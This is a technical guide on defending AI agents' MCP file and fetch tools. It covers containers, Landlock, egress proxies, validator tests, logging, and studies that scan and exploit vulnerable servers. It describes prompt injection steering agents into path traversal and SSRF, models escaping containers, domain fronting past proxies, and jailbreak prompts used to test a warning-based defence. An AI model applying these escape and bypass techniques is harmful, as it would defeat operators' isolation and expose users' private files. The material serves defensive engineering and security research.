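A browser tool needs a proxy and a firewall because its own code can't check every request the browser makes. `read_file` and `fetch_url` also benefit from such outside limits, since their checks may contain undiscovered mistakes. The server in EscapeRoute correctly determined that a file was outside the root, but an error handler then discarded the result. For each promise an operator makes, such as "the agent never reads Maria's files", it helps to ask what would still enforce it if the tool's check approved everything.

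The kernel and the network can enforce a rule only if the operator can express it in terms of accounts, directories, processes or addresses. The operator can do this for rules about Maria's home directory and internal networks, but not for rules that depend on who is asking.

### Limits on files

The oldest of these limits is a separate user account. The operator runs the tools as `agent-tools`, which owns nothing outside the working directory, and the kernel checks that account's permissions whenever a tool opens a file. In Beber's demonstration, Claude could read `/etc/sudoers` because it was running for a privileged user. Under `agent-tools`, the kernel would have refused, even if the server's path check had allowed the read. The account can still read anything that all users can read, which on some systems includes home directories. The limit also fails if the account belongs to a powerful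 group. For example, on a typical installation anyone in the `docker` group can start a container with the whole disk mounted.

A container gives the tool a different file system, which holds only the program's own files and the directories that the operator mounts. The documentation agent's file server could run like this:

```sh
docker run --rm -i --read-only --network none \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
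  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/agent/work,dst=/srv/agent/work,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/agent/work/drafts,dst=/srv/agent/work/drafts \
  file-tools
```

The server can read the working directory and write only in `drafts`, provided that user 10001 has those permissions on the host. If `reports/latest` is a symbolic link to `/home/maria/private`, the link fails because the kernel looks for its target in the container's file system, where `/home/maria` doesn't exist. This is true even if somebody created the link after the tool's check. A hard link to Maria's diary would still work if user 10001 has permission to read the file, because the link makes the file part of the mounted directory.

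Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. For operators who need stronger isolation, Anthropic suggests gVisor, which handles system calls in place of the host kernel, or a separate virtual machine. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi cites one in runc, which many container systems use, that left a handle to a host directory open and let a crafted container reach the host's files (CVE-2024-21626). He also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put into containers. Some were simple misconfigurations. For instance, an operator who mounts Docker's control socket in the container gives the agent control of the host.

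Operators should check which tools a sandbox covers. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to restrict the shell commands it runs, and every program started by those commands inherits the restrictions. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside this sandbox. Running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine covers them too.

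For an agent that runs shell commands, a list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for limits outside the tool's own code. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, which used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

### Landlock

On Linux, a program can also restrict itself without administrator rights, using a kernel feature called Landlock. The program opens each directory it needs, gives the kernel the directory handles with a list of permitted actions, and asks the kernel to enforce the rules. From then on, the program can add restrictions but never remove them, and any process it starts inherits them. The kernel applies the rules to the file it reaches after following any symbolic links, so an attacker can't use a link to get around them.

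Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes several gaps that matter for a file tool:

- Files that the program opened before the restriction stay open.
- Landlock can't yet restrict `stat`, `chmod` and some similar calls. A tool with a broken path check could therefore still reveal whether Maria has a file called `lawsuit.txt`, though it couldn't read it.
- Network rules cover port numbers and not addresses. A rule that permits port 443 permits it on internal machines too. For a file server, which needs no network, a program can refuse all TCP connections, and on recent kernels UDP as well.
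- Before version 8 of the Landlock interface, the restriction applied only to the thread that requested it and to that thread's children. A server that had already started other threads was only partly restricted.

A small launcher that restricts itself and then starts the server avoids the problem with threads. But the launcher must also allow reads of the directories that hold the server's interpreter and libraries, so a broken `read_file` could read those.

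Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program uses whatever protections the running kernel supports. This suits software that has to run on many machines. But an operator who relies on Landlock to keep the agent out of Maria's files should have the launcher refuse to start the server when the kernel lacks a required feature. Otherwise, the protection can disappear without anyone noticing.

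### Limits on the network

A firewall rule can block the account that runs `fetch_url` from reaching internal address ranges. The rule checks the numeric destination of each packet, so unusual spellings of an address, DNS rebinding and redirects don't get past it. It has to cover both IPv4 and IPv6. On Linux, container traffic usually passes through different firewall rules from the host's own traffic, so an operator who adds the rule in only one place may leave the container unrestricted.

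Most machines use a DNS server at an internal address, so the firewall has to permit that address. This leaves a small leak, because looking up `maria-smith.attacker.example` sends the name to the attacker's DNS server even if the tool never connects. A firewall also can't reliably enforce a list of hosts, since thousands of sites may share an IP address.

An egress proxy, through which all outgoing requests pass, can enforce such a list. The operator puts `fetch_url` in its own network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes separate network interfaces and routes. The namespace has a route only to the proxy, so if an HTTP library ignores the proxy setting, its connection fails. The proxy has to take over the DNS lookup and address check from `safe_fetch`, which sends it the host name. `safe_fetch` still checks the URL, redirects and credentials.

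For HTTPS, an ordinary proxy receives only the host and port before the encrypted connection begins. Anthropic warns that code in a sandbox may be able to get past such a proxy by domain fronting. The code connects through the proxy to an allowed host, then puts a different host in the `Host` header of the encrypted request. If one provider serves both sites, it may return the second site. `fetch_url` sets the `Host` header itself, so the model can't do this unless it can choose headers or run code. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two host names, but it then handles every password and page in readable form, so it needs careful protection.

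A proxy that reads requests can enforce narrower rules than a list of hosts can. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Git in Claude Code's web version. The Git program in the sandbox uses a credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the operation, for example that the agent is pushing to the configured branch, then adds the real GitHub token. The real token never enters the sandbox, so the agent can't leak it.

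### Metadata services that require a token

Amazon's cloud metadata service has its own protection against SSRF. AWS explains that in version 2 (IMDSv2), a program must first send a PUT request to get a secret token, then include that token in every later request. A fetch tool can't get the token if it sends only GET requests and the model can't choose the headers. According to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, the service also rejects PUT requests with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add when they forward a request.

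The reply containing the token also has a hop limit, the number of network steps it may take before a router discards it. With a limit of one, the reply reaches a program on the machine itself but normally not one in a container with its own network. AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that Amazon Linux 2023 requires version 2 by default but sets the hop limit to two so that containers can use the service. An operator whose containers don't need cloud credentials should lower it to one.

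The token doesn't protect against an agent that can run code, since the code can send the PUT request itself. It also doesn't help if version 1 is still enabled. For most agents, blocking the service's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses is simpler. The machine's cloud account should also have few permissions in case the block fails.

### With the path check broken

Suppose a change to `locate` makes it approve every path, and the file server is running in the container above. An injected instruction asks `read_file` for several files:

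| Path from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| `/home/maria/diary.md` | No such file |
| `/etc/passwd` | The container's own list of accounts, which has little value |
| `/srv/agent/work/.env` | The file's contents, if somebody left one there |
| `/proc/self/environ` | The environment variables the server started with, including any key passed that way |

Maria's files are safe. However, any rule that blocks file names inside the root, such as one against `.env`, stops working, and secrets given to the server itself are exposed. A file server needs no keys, so it should start without any.

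`write_file` can still change only `drafts`, because the operator mounted that directory separately. With a single writable mount, the broken check would also let the model change `.git/config`. If a developer later ran `git add` on the host, Git would run the attacker's filter outside the container, with the developer's permissions.

### With the URL check broken

Now suppose `checkUrl` approves everything, but the documentation agent's requests go through a proxy that permits only port 443 on `docs.example.org`.

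| URL from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| `http://10.0.0.7/` | The proxy refuses |
| `https://docs.example.org/go?to=https://attacker.example/` | The first request succeeds, and the proxy refuses the redirect's destination |
| `https://docs.example.org/?q=` followed by text from a draft | The request succeeds, and the text may appear in the site's log |
| `file:///srv/agent/work/notes.md` | If the HTTP client supports `file:` URLs, it reads the disk without contacting the proxy |

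The third request would also have passed a working `checkUrl`. The last is a new loss that only a limit on file access can contain, so the fetch tool should run in a container that doesn't include the working directory.

A research assistant would lose more protection. Its proxy has to permit any public host, so it would still block internal addresses but would let the model send private text to an attacker's site. Any rule in the tool that limited the model to URLs already in the conversation would also stop applying.

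Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with network access can leak data that the agent can read, and that an agent can still change code in a project directory mounted as writable. These warnings are more accurate than Anthropic's claim, when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox, that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

### What an outer limit can't distinguish

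Suppose a company offers the documentation agent to many customers and keeps their files in directories such as `/srv/agent/work/maria` and `/srv/agent/work/tom`. If one server handles everyone and mounts `/srv/agent/work`, the kernel lets it access every customer's directory. When Tom's agent requests a file in Maria's directory, only the tool's check can block the request. The company can have the kernel enforce the separation by running a separate container for each customer, with only that customer's directory mounted. This takes more memory and some management work, but it is usually worth it for private files.

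The kernel also applies one set of permissions to two tools in the same process, even if `read_file` needs the whole working directory and `write_file` needs only `drafts`. Landlock can give two threads different rules, but as Salaün notes, "threads are not security boundaries", since they share memory. The tools need separate processes for the kernel to enforce different limits on them. Separating `read_file` from `fetch_url` is especially useful, because then no process can both read private files and reach the network. But the model can still copy text from one tool's result into the other's parameters.

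Nobody has good figures for how much a strong sandbox makes up for a weak check, or the reverse. Rashidi found almost no papers that compared isolation and access control on the same tasks.

### Instructions to the model as a defence

The SPELLSMITH system, which Shi and colleagues developed, tries to stop a bad call before it leaves the model. It is meant for servers whose code the operator can't inspect or change. It works in three steps:

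1. A program examines each tool's name, description and parameters and estimates what could go wrong. A tool that takes a path, for instance, may be open to path traversal.
2. SPELLSMITH adds this to the tool's description. The new text names the risky operation, the parameters that may hold untrusted text, the likely types of flaw, and the requests that the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, the model has to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments, and refuse or revise the call if it looks unsafe. It may also review a result that could influence later calls.

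The server's code stays the same. To test the system, Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws in 45 MCP servers, using ten known jailbreak strategies (ways of wording a request so that a model is less likely to refuse it). They tested one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded at least once:

| Text added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
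|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Warning matched to the tool | 9.09% | 0.13% |

Reflection alone reduced the number of successful prompts from 506 to 25, and adding matched warnings reduced it to one. Warning the model at all seems to matter much more than identifying the right flaw, because warnings about the wrong flaw did nearly as well. With reflection, they let through three more prompts than matched warnings did, a difference that could be chance. The study measured only successful attacks, so the results don't show how often the extra caution made the model refuse harmless calls.

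Shi and colleagues argue that SPELLSMITH is needed because code repairs are slow, laborious and sometimes incomplete. In their sample, repairs took an average of 37.3 days after the flaw became public and changed an average of 203.6 lines in 3.3 files. Four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable, a problem that Markdownify's first patch illustrates. The best argument for SPELLSMITH is that an operator who can't repair a server can still immediately change what the model reads about it. The average of 203.6 lines is weaker evidence because a few large rewrites could have raised it substantially.

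The 9.8% of repairs that failed and the 0.13% of prompts that succeeded measure different things. Each of the 37 successful repairs removed a flaw for every prompt and caller, whereas SPELLSMITH left all the flaws in place and made GPT-4o less likely to trigger them.

The 0.13% rate is also not an upper limit on an attacker's chances. One success in 792 prompts would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.7%, even if the prompts were a random sample of what attackers will try. Real attackers change a prompt until it works and then reuse it, and a fixed set of prompts can't measure how well the defence would hold up against that. The prompts also seem to present the malicious request as the user's own. The documentation agent faces a harder case, in which the user's request is innocent, the malicious instruction is in a web page, and the model that reconsiders the call has also read that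 page.

Ordinary code can apply a rule without depending on the model's judgement. Rashidi cites the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, so its refusals don't depend on how persuasive a prompt is. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming nobody had compromised the checking program. The two systems were tested differently, so their results don't show which is better.

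The SPELLSMITH results support adding warnings and a reflection step until a flawed server is repaired, at least with GPT-4o and prompts like those in the test, but they don't justify postponing the repair. If the flaw is in a file or fetch tool, an operator can also move the server the same day into a container with one mount and restricted network access. If the container would still expose something important, the tool should stay off until the code is fixed.

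## Testing a validator, and what scans of deployed servers have found

A file or fetch tool with a broken check can work well for months because ordinary requests never reach the broken part. A reviewer has to send it unusual requests and check what it did with them.

### Recording what the tool did

Tests should record which file the tool opened and which address it contacted, because an error message is poor evidence that the validator blocked access. The server in EscapeRoute raised "Access denied" internally and then opened the file anyway, and a fetch tool can report a refusal after it has connected. A well-designed tool also gives the same reply for a forbidden file and a missing one, so the reply doesn't show whether the validator rejected the path.

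For file tests, the reviewer can put a file containing a random marker string outside the allowed root. After each read, the test searches everything the tool returned, including error messages, for that string. After each write, it compares the outside directory with a copy made beforehand.

For network tests, the tool can run in a closed network with its own DNS server, a simulated public web server and an internal server. The simulated public server can't use a documentation address such as `192.0.2.1`, because `is_public` rejects those. If the network has no route to the internet, the reviewer can safely give that server an ordinary public address. The internal server should count TCP connections as well as HTTP requests. If the address check is broken and the URL begins with `https`, the tool will connect and then fail on the certificate, and the web server's request log will show nothing.

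Tests should call the tool without going through a model, because models often change an argument before sending it. Sun and colleagues describe an example in lanhu-mcp, a server that extracted a project number from a URL and used it in a file path without checking it. When their system put a path where the number belonged, the agent replaced it with a number. The system needed five rounds of rewording to demonstrate the flaw, so a reviewer who tried once in a chat window would probably have missed it.

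Container and firewall restrictions can also hide a broken check. The reviewer should run the tests twice on a disposable virtual machine, first with only the tool's checks on and then with only the restrictions on. Some tests will fail in the second run, and the operator should decide whether those failures are acceptable.

### Tests for the example agent

Tests 1 to 14 and 20 use the documentation agent. The other tests use the research assistant, which accepts any public host. `reports/latest` is a link to `2026-10` unless a test changes it.

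| | Input or condition | Expected result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `drafts/guide.md` | Opens that file | Ordinary use |
| 2 | Read `reports/latest/summary.txt` | Opens `reports/2026-10/summary.txt` | Links inside the root |
| 3 | The same path, with `latest` linked to `/home/maria/private` | Refuses | Links out of the root |
| 4 | Read `old/notes.md`, with `old` linked to `/srv/agent/work_old` | Refuses | Comparison by whole components |
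| 5 | Read `/srv/agent/work/drafts/guide.md` | Refuses | Relative paths only |
| 6 | Read `drafts/../drafts/guide.md` | Refuses | No `..` |
| 7 | Write `drafts/new.md`, which doesn't exist | Creates it in `drafts` | New files |
| 8 | Write `drafts/new.md`, a link to a missing file in Maria's home directory | Creates nothing in her home directory | Links to missing files |
| 9 | Write `reports/new.md` | Refuses | Separate root for writing |
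| 10 | Write `drafts/.GIT/config`, with `drafts/.GIT` already present | Refuses | Protected names in any capitalisation |
| 11 | Search for the marker string, with a link in `drafts` to the outside file | Finds nothing | Checks during a search |
| 12 | `drafts` becomes a link to an outside directory after the check | Neither reads nor changes the outside file | Opening from a directory handle |
| 13 | Fetch `https://docs.example.org/install` | Returns the page | Ordinary use |
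| 14 | Fetch `https://docs.example.org.attacker.example/` | Contacts nothing | Comparison of the whole host |
| 15 | Fetch `https://[::ffff:10.0.0.7]/` | Contacts nothing | Addresses in any spelling |
| 16 | A host name has one public and one internal address | Contacts nothing | Every address must be public |
| 17 | A host name has no address at the first lookup and an internal one afterwards | Contacts nothing | Empty lookups |
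| 18 | A host name leads to the public server at the first lookup and the internal one afterwards | Contacts only the public server | No second lookup |
| 19 | A public page redirects to `https://10.0.0.7/` | Contacts only the public server | Address check at every redirect |
| 20 | `docs.example.org` redirects to another public host | Contacts only `docs.example.org` | Allowlist at every redirect |
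| 21 | The same redirect, while the tool holds a token for `docs.example.org` | Sends the second host no token | Credentials tied to a host |
| 22 | `HTTPS_PROXY` contains the address of a test proxy | Sends the proxy nothing | No accidental proxy |

Tests 1, 2, 7 and 13 are important because a tool that refused every request would pass most of the others.

Test 4 uses a link so that the path reaches the comparison. The tool would refuse `../work_old/notes.md` because of the `..`, so a test with that input would pass even if the comparison were wrong. Tests 5 and 6 use paths that lead back inside the root for the same reason. To find out whether a test works, the reviewer can remove the rule it covers from a copy of the code and confirm that the test then fails. If another part of the code enforces the same rule, the reviewer has to remove that too.

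A tool that runs on Windows also needs tests for the Windows path forms, and these have to run on Windows.

### Changing a name during the call

A background process that keeps swapping a link may miss the short gap between the check and the opening. For test 12, it is more reliable to make the swap at a chosen point. This version wraps `locate` so that the directory changes as soon as the check has finished:

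```python
def test_directory_swapped_after_check(monkeypatch):
    real_locate = files.locate

    def locate_then_swap(text, new_file=False):
        target = real_locate(text, new_file)
        (WORK / "drafts").rename(WORK / "drafts_before")
        (WORK / "drafts").symlink_to(OUTSIDE)
        return target

    monkeypatch.setattr(files, "locate", locate_then_swap)
    try:
        with files.open_in_root("drafts/guide.md") as file:
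            result = file.read()
    except (files.PathRefused, OSError):
        result = ""

    assert (WORK / "drafts").is_symlink()   # the swap really happened
    assert MARKER not in result
```

`OUTSIDE` contains another `guide.md` with the marker string. If `open_in_root` opened the approved path by name, it would read that file and the last line would fail. A similar test should attempt a write.

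In test 18, the DNS server has to count IPv4 and IPv6 queries separately. Otherwise the check itself could receive the internal address, as could happen in the WeKnora demonstration, and the test would pass without reaching the second lookup.

### Questions for a code review

Tests cover only the tools and situations that the reviewer thought of. Reading the code can reveal others.

- **Which values can become a path or URL, or part of one?** In lanhu-mcp, the dangerous value was one piece of a parameter that looked like an ordinary web address.
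- **Which calls reach files or the network without using the shared functions?** Searching for `open` and `fetch` is not enough. The analyser that Sun and colleagues built recognises 69 JavaScript functions and 133 Python functions that can take a file path, including functions that copy files, list directories or parse XML.
- **Does a path or URL become part of a shell command?** The desktop agent bytebot put a file path into a command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could use this to run other commands, and a containment check alone might not have stopped it.
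- **Does the code use the object it checked?** A variable that still holds the model's original string after the check deserves a closer look.
- **What happens when a step fails?** The reviewer should follow every exception, timeout and empty result to the end and make sure that none of them leads to approval.
- **Which settings turn a check off?** Their defaults should be safe, and an operator should be able to see that a check is off.
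- **Who controls the value behind each suppressed warning?**

### What to log

A log that contains only the model's string can't explain a path or URL failure. It needs both the requested name and what the name turned out to mean:

| Field | File tool | Fetch tool |
|---|---|---|
| `call`, `tool` | An identifier for the call, and the tool's name | The same, plus the number of redirects so far |
| `requested` | The path as the model wrote it | The URL from the model or the redirect |
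| `resolved` | The canonical path | The parsed host and every address found |
| `used` | The device and inode numbers of the open file, which together identify it | The address the tool connected to |
| `verdict`, `rule` | Allowed or refused, and the rule that decided | The same |

Test 3 would produce a record like this:

```json
{"call": "c-1840", "tool": "read_file",
 "requested": "reports/latest/summary.txt",
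 "resolved": "/home/maria/private/summary.txt",
 "used": null, "verdict": "refused", "rule": "outside root"}
```

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) recommends that servers log every tool call with its full parameter values and raise an alert for signs of attack such as `../` in a path. That alert would miss the request above, which contains nothing suspicious until the tool resolves it. An alert for any canonical path outside the root would catch it.

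Logging full parameter values can also record private text, such as the contents of a draft or a search term in a URL. For `write_file`, logging the length and a hash of the contents is usually enough. URLs are harder to shorten, because the part that looks like private data may be evidence of a leak. The operator should therefore keep the log where the agent's tools can't read it and limit who else has access. The log should also include allowed calls, because successful attacks will be among them.

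### Static analysis

Researchers have looked for these flaws in large numbers of MCP servers in three main ways. The one that takes the least effort is static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analyser starts from values an outsider can influence, such as tool parameters, and follows them through the program. It reports a possible flaw if one of these values reaches a file or network call without passing a check that the analyser recognises.

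Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, applied this method to 222 Python repositories, selected from projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They used CodeQL, a similar program called Joern and, on some repositories, Cisco's scanner for MCP servers. The tools reported possible path traversal in 82 repositories, or 37%.

Somebody still has to check the matches from these scans. Kumar and colleagues drafted their 54 Joern queries with a language model, then revised them until they ran without errors and behaved consistently, but this doesn't show how many of the matches are real flaws. An analyser can flag a tool that is meant to open any file the user chooses, or safe code whose check it doesn't recognise.

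An analyser that only looks for whether a check exists may miss a check that is wrong. The code in EscapeRoute did call `realpath`, for example. Static analysis also has trouble with files that another program opens, and it can't determine what a host name will resolve to. Even a correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and ToolHive's developers didn't act on theirs.

Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, and their analysis tool found exploitable flaws in 833. These two numbers don't give a valid rate, because the 833 came only from the registries that link to code hosted elsewhere, while the total also includes two registries that host servers themselves. The flaws also aren't limited to paths and URLs.

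### Exploit confirmation

The second method makes a real agent trigger the suspected flaw. Sun and colleagues' system, VIPER-MCP, starts with static analysis and identifies the tool containing each suspicious route. It then writes prompts meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value. Code added to the server records what reaches each file, network and shell function, and VIPER-MCP uses those records to improve the next prompt.

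A scan of 39,884 repositories counted a finding only if the agent called the intended tool, the harmful value reached the dangerous function and the result was observable. These criteria test the effect of the call, so the 106 confirmed flaws are much stronger evidence than static warnings.

The paper doesn't divide all 106 by type, but it does list the flaws that had received CVE numbers. There are 66 entries for 67 numbers, perhaps because one entry contains two kinds of flaw:

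| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 |
| Path traversal | 23 |
| SSRF | 8 |
| Both path traversal and SSRF | 1 |

Path and URL flaws therefore account for 32 of the 66 entries, or 48%.

Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws. It triggered flaws in 120, a miss rate of 7.7%. But VIPER-MCP had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. According to the paper, the ten servers it missed had kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among the 63 whose flaws other people had found. The miss rate on those 63 was about 16%. If the paper's explanation is right, VIPER-MCP missed none of the path and URL flaws in the set.

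That result probably doesn't extend to subtle mistakes. VIPER-MCP's first stage treats path resolution and URL validation as defences and raises an alert only when a value can get through without passing any of them, so a server with a faulty check might never reach the second stage. Prompts also can't swap a directory or change a DNS answer during a call, so the system is unlikely to find the races in tests 12 and 18. It covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it must be able to start the server, which is difficult if the server depends on an outside service.

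The results also depend on the model used. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the prompts, it often refused, and the system triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 servers. With GPT-5.4-mini in the same role, the system triggered flaws in 88. An attack may therefore fail because of the model, even if the server is vulnerable.

The same experiment included two existing scanners. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a server without first analysing its code, missed 64% of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 43% of those that two experts had judged safe. Cisco's scanner, which in this test relied mainly on tool descriptions, missed 73% and wrongly flagged 25%. VIPER-MCP had an advantage because it had supplied half of the vulnerable set, but the gap is still wide enough that a clean scan shouldn't replace the tests above.

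### Live probing

The third method is to send requests to servers that are already running. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them with the open-source tool Corvus. The paper reported SSRF on 29 of those tested, or 7%. It also reported 24 servers with faults in how they handle resource addresses, a category that includes path traversal.

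To look for SSRF, Corvus gave each tool that accepts a URL the address of a cloud metadata service. It reported a flaw if the reply contained text typical of such a service or took at least five seconds longer than the reply to a comparison request. In one case the reply took 11.9 seconds, and the comparison took 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and that its cloud credentials were therefore accessible.

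A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so the 11.9-second delay looks more like a connection attempt that got no answer. The tool probably did accept an address it should have refused, which is a flaw, but the delay doesn't show that any credentials were within reach. The test can also miss flaws. If an internal machine refuses the connection, the tool gets an error quickly and may reply well within five seconds.

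The figure of 29 is also uncertain, because Padilla checked 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand and describes the totals from the automatic tests as estimates. Rechecking the totals would be hard, because 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July were unreachable three days later.

Live probing can find problems that come from how an operator has set up a server and can't be found by reading the source code. But it can't reach the many servers that run on users' own computers, and Padilla tested only servers that didn't require a login. Operators can get better evidence by probing their own servers the same way, with an internal listener that records every connection.

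### Studies of published vulnerabilities

Two other studies start from previously reported flaws. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from reports in popular GitHub projects. In 43 of the 53 (81.13%), outside input reached a dangerous operation without adequate checking. Most of these 43 were command injection, nine were path traversal and three were SSRF.

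He, Patel and Wang began with 119 CVE records, up to February 2026, that mentioned MCP, an abbreviation with many other meanings, including in chip packaging and industrial control. After they removed unrelated, incomplete and duplicate records, 24 remained. Five of these were path traversal vulnerabilities, and none was in an SSRF category.

That list contains no SSRF flaws, although Markdownify's (CVE-2025-5276) was already public. It also omits both EscapeRoute flaws, which were public by then too. He and colleagues say that their filter kept every known high-severity case from public advisories, which is hard to reconcile with the omission of EscapeRoute. They also describe the dataset as an early snapshot, which is the safer way to treat it.

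### Why the rates don't agree

| Study | What it examined | Path and URL findings | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python repositories | Path traversal in 82 repositories | A match in the code |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | 32 of the 66 entries in the CVE list | An effect produced through an agent |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet without a login | SSRF on 29 servers | A slow reply or typical metadata text |
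| Shi and colleagues | 53 reported vulnerabilities | 9 path traversal, 3 SSRF | A public report that the researchers judged valid |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVE records | 5 path traversal | A CVE record that passed their filter |

Kumar and colleagues flagged path traversal in 37% of repositories. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 flaws of three kinds in 39,884 repositories, about one for every 376. Both results can be correct because Kumar's team chose popular projects and counted possible flaws, while Sun's team included thousands of obscure projects and counted only flaws they had confirmed with a working attack. The true share of vulnerable servers could lie anywhere between the two figures, and it probably differs between popular and obscure projects.

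The 81.13%, by contrast, is a share of known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable. It would rise if researchers spent more time looking for command injection. The two studies of published flaws also draw on many of the same public records, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Whether unrelated teams make the same mistake

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported the flaws in JPMorgan's documentation server and Google's MCP Toolbox, claims that unrelated teams keep producing the same flaw. He bases this on five cases that he reported himself.

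The cases show that large organisations with experienced developers can make this kind of mistake. But "the same flaw" is a loose description, because JPMorgan's server had a tool that never checked the URL, while Google's Toolbox cleaned its parameters and then followed redirects without checking them. The cases also can't show how common the problem is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and a list of successful reports leaves out servers without the flaw.

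The CVE list from Sun and colleagues supports the broader claim better. Its 32 entries for path and URL flaws come from 32 repositories owned by 31 GitHub accounts. The developers may not have made their mistakes independently, since some may have copied the same example or used the same coding assistant.
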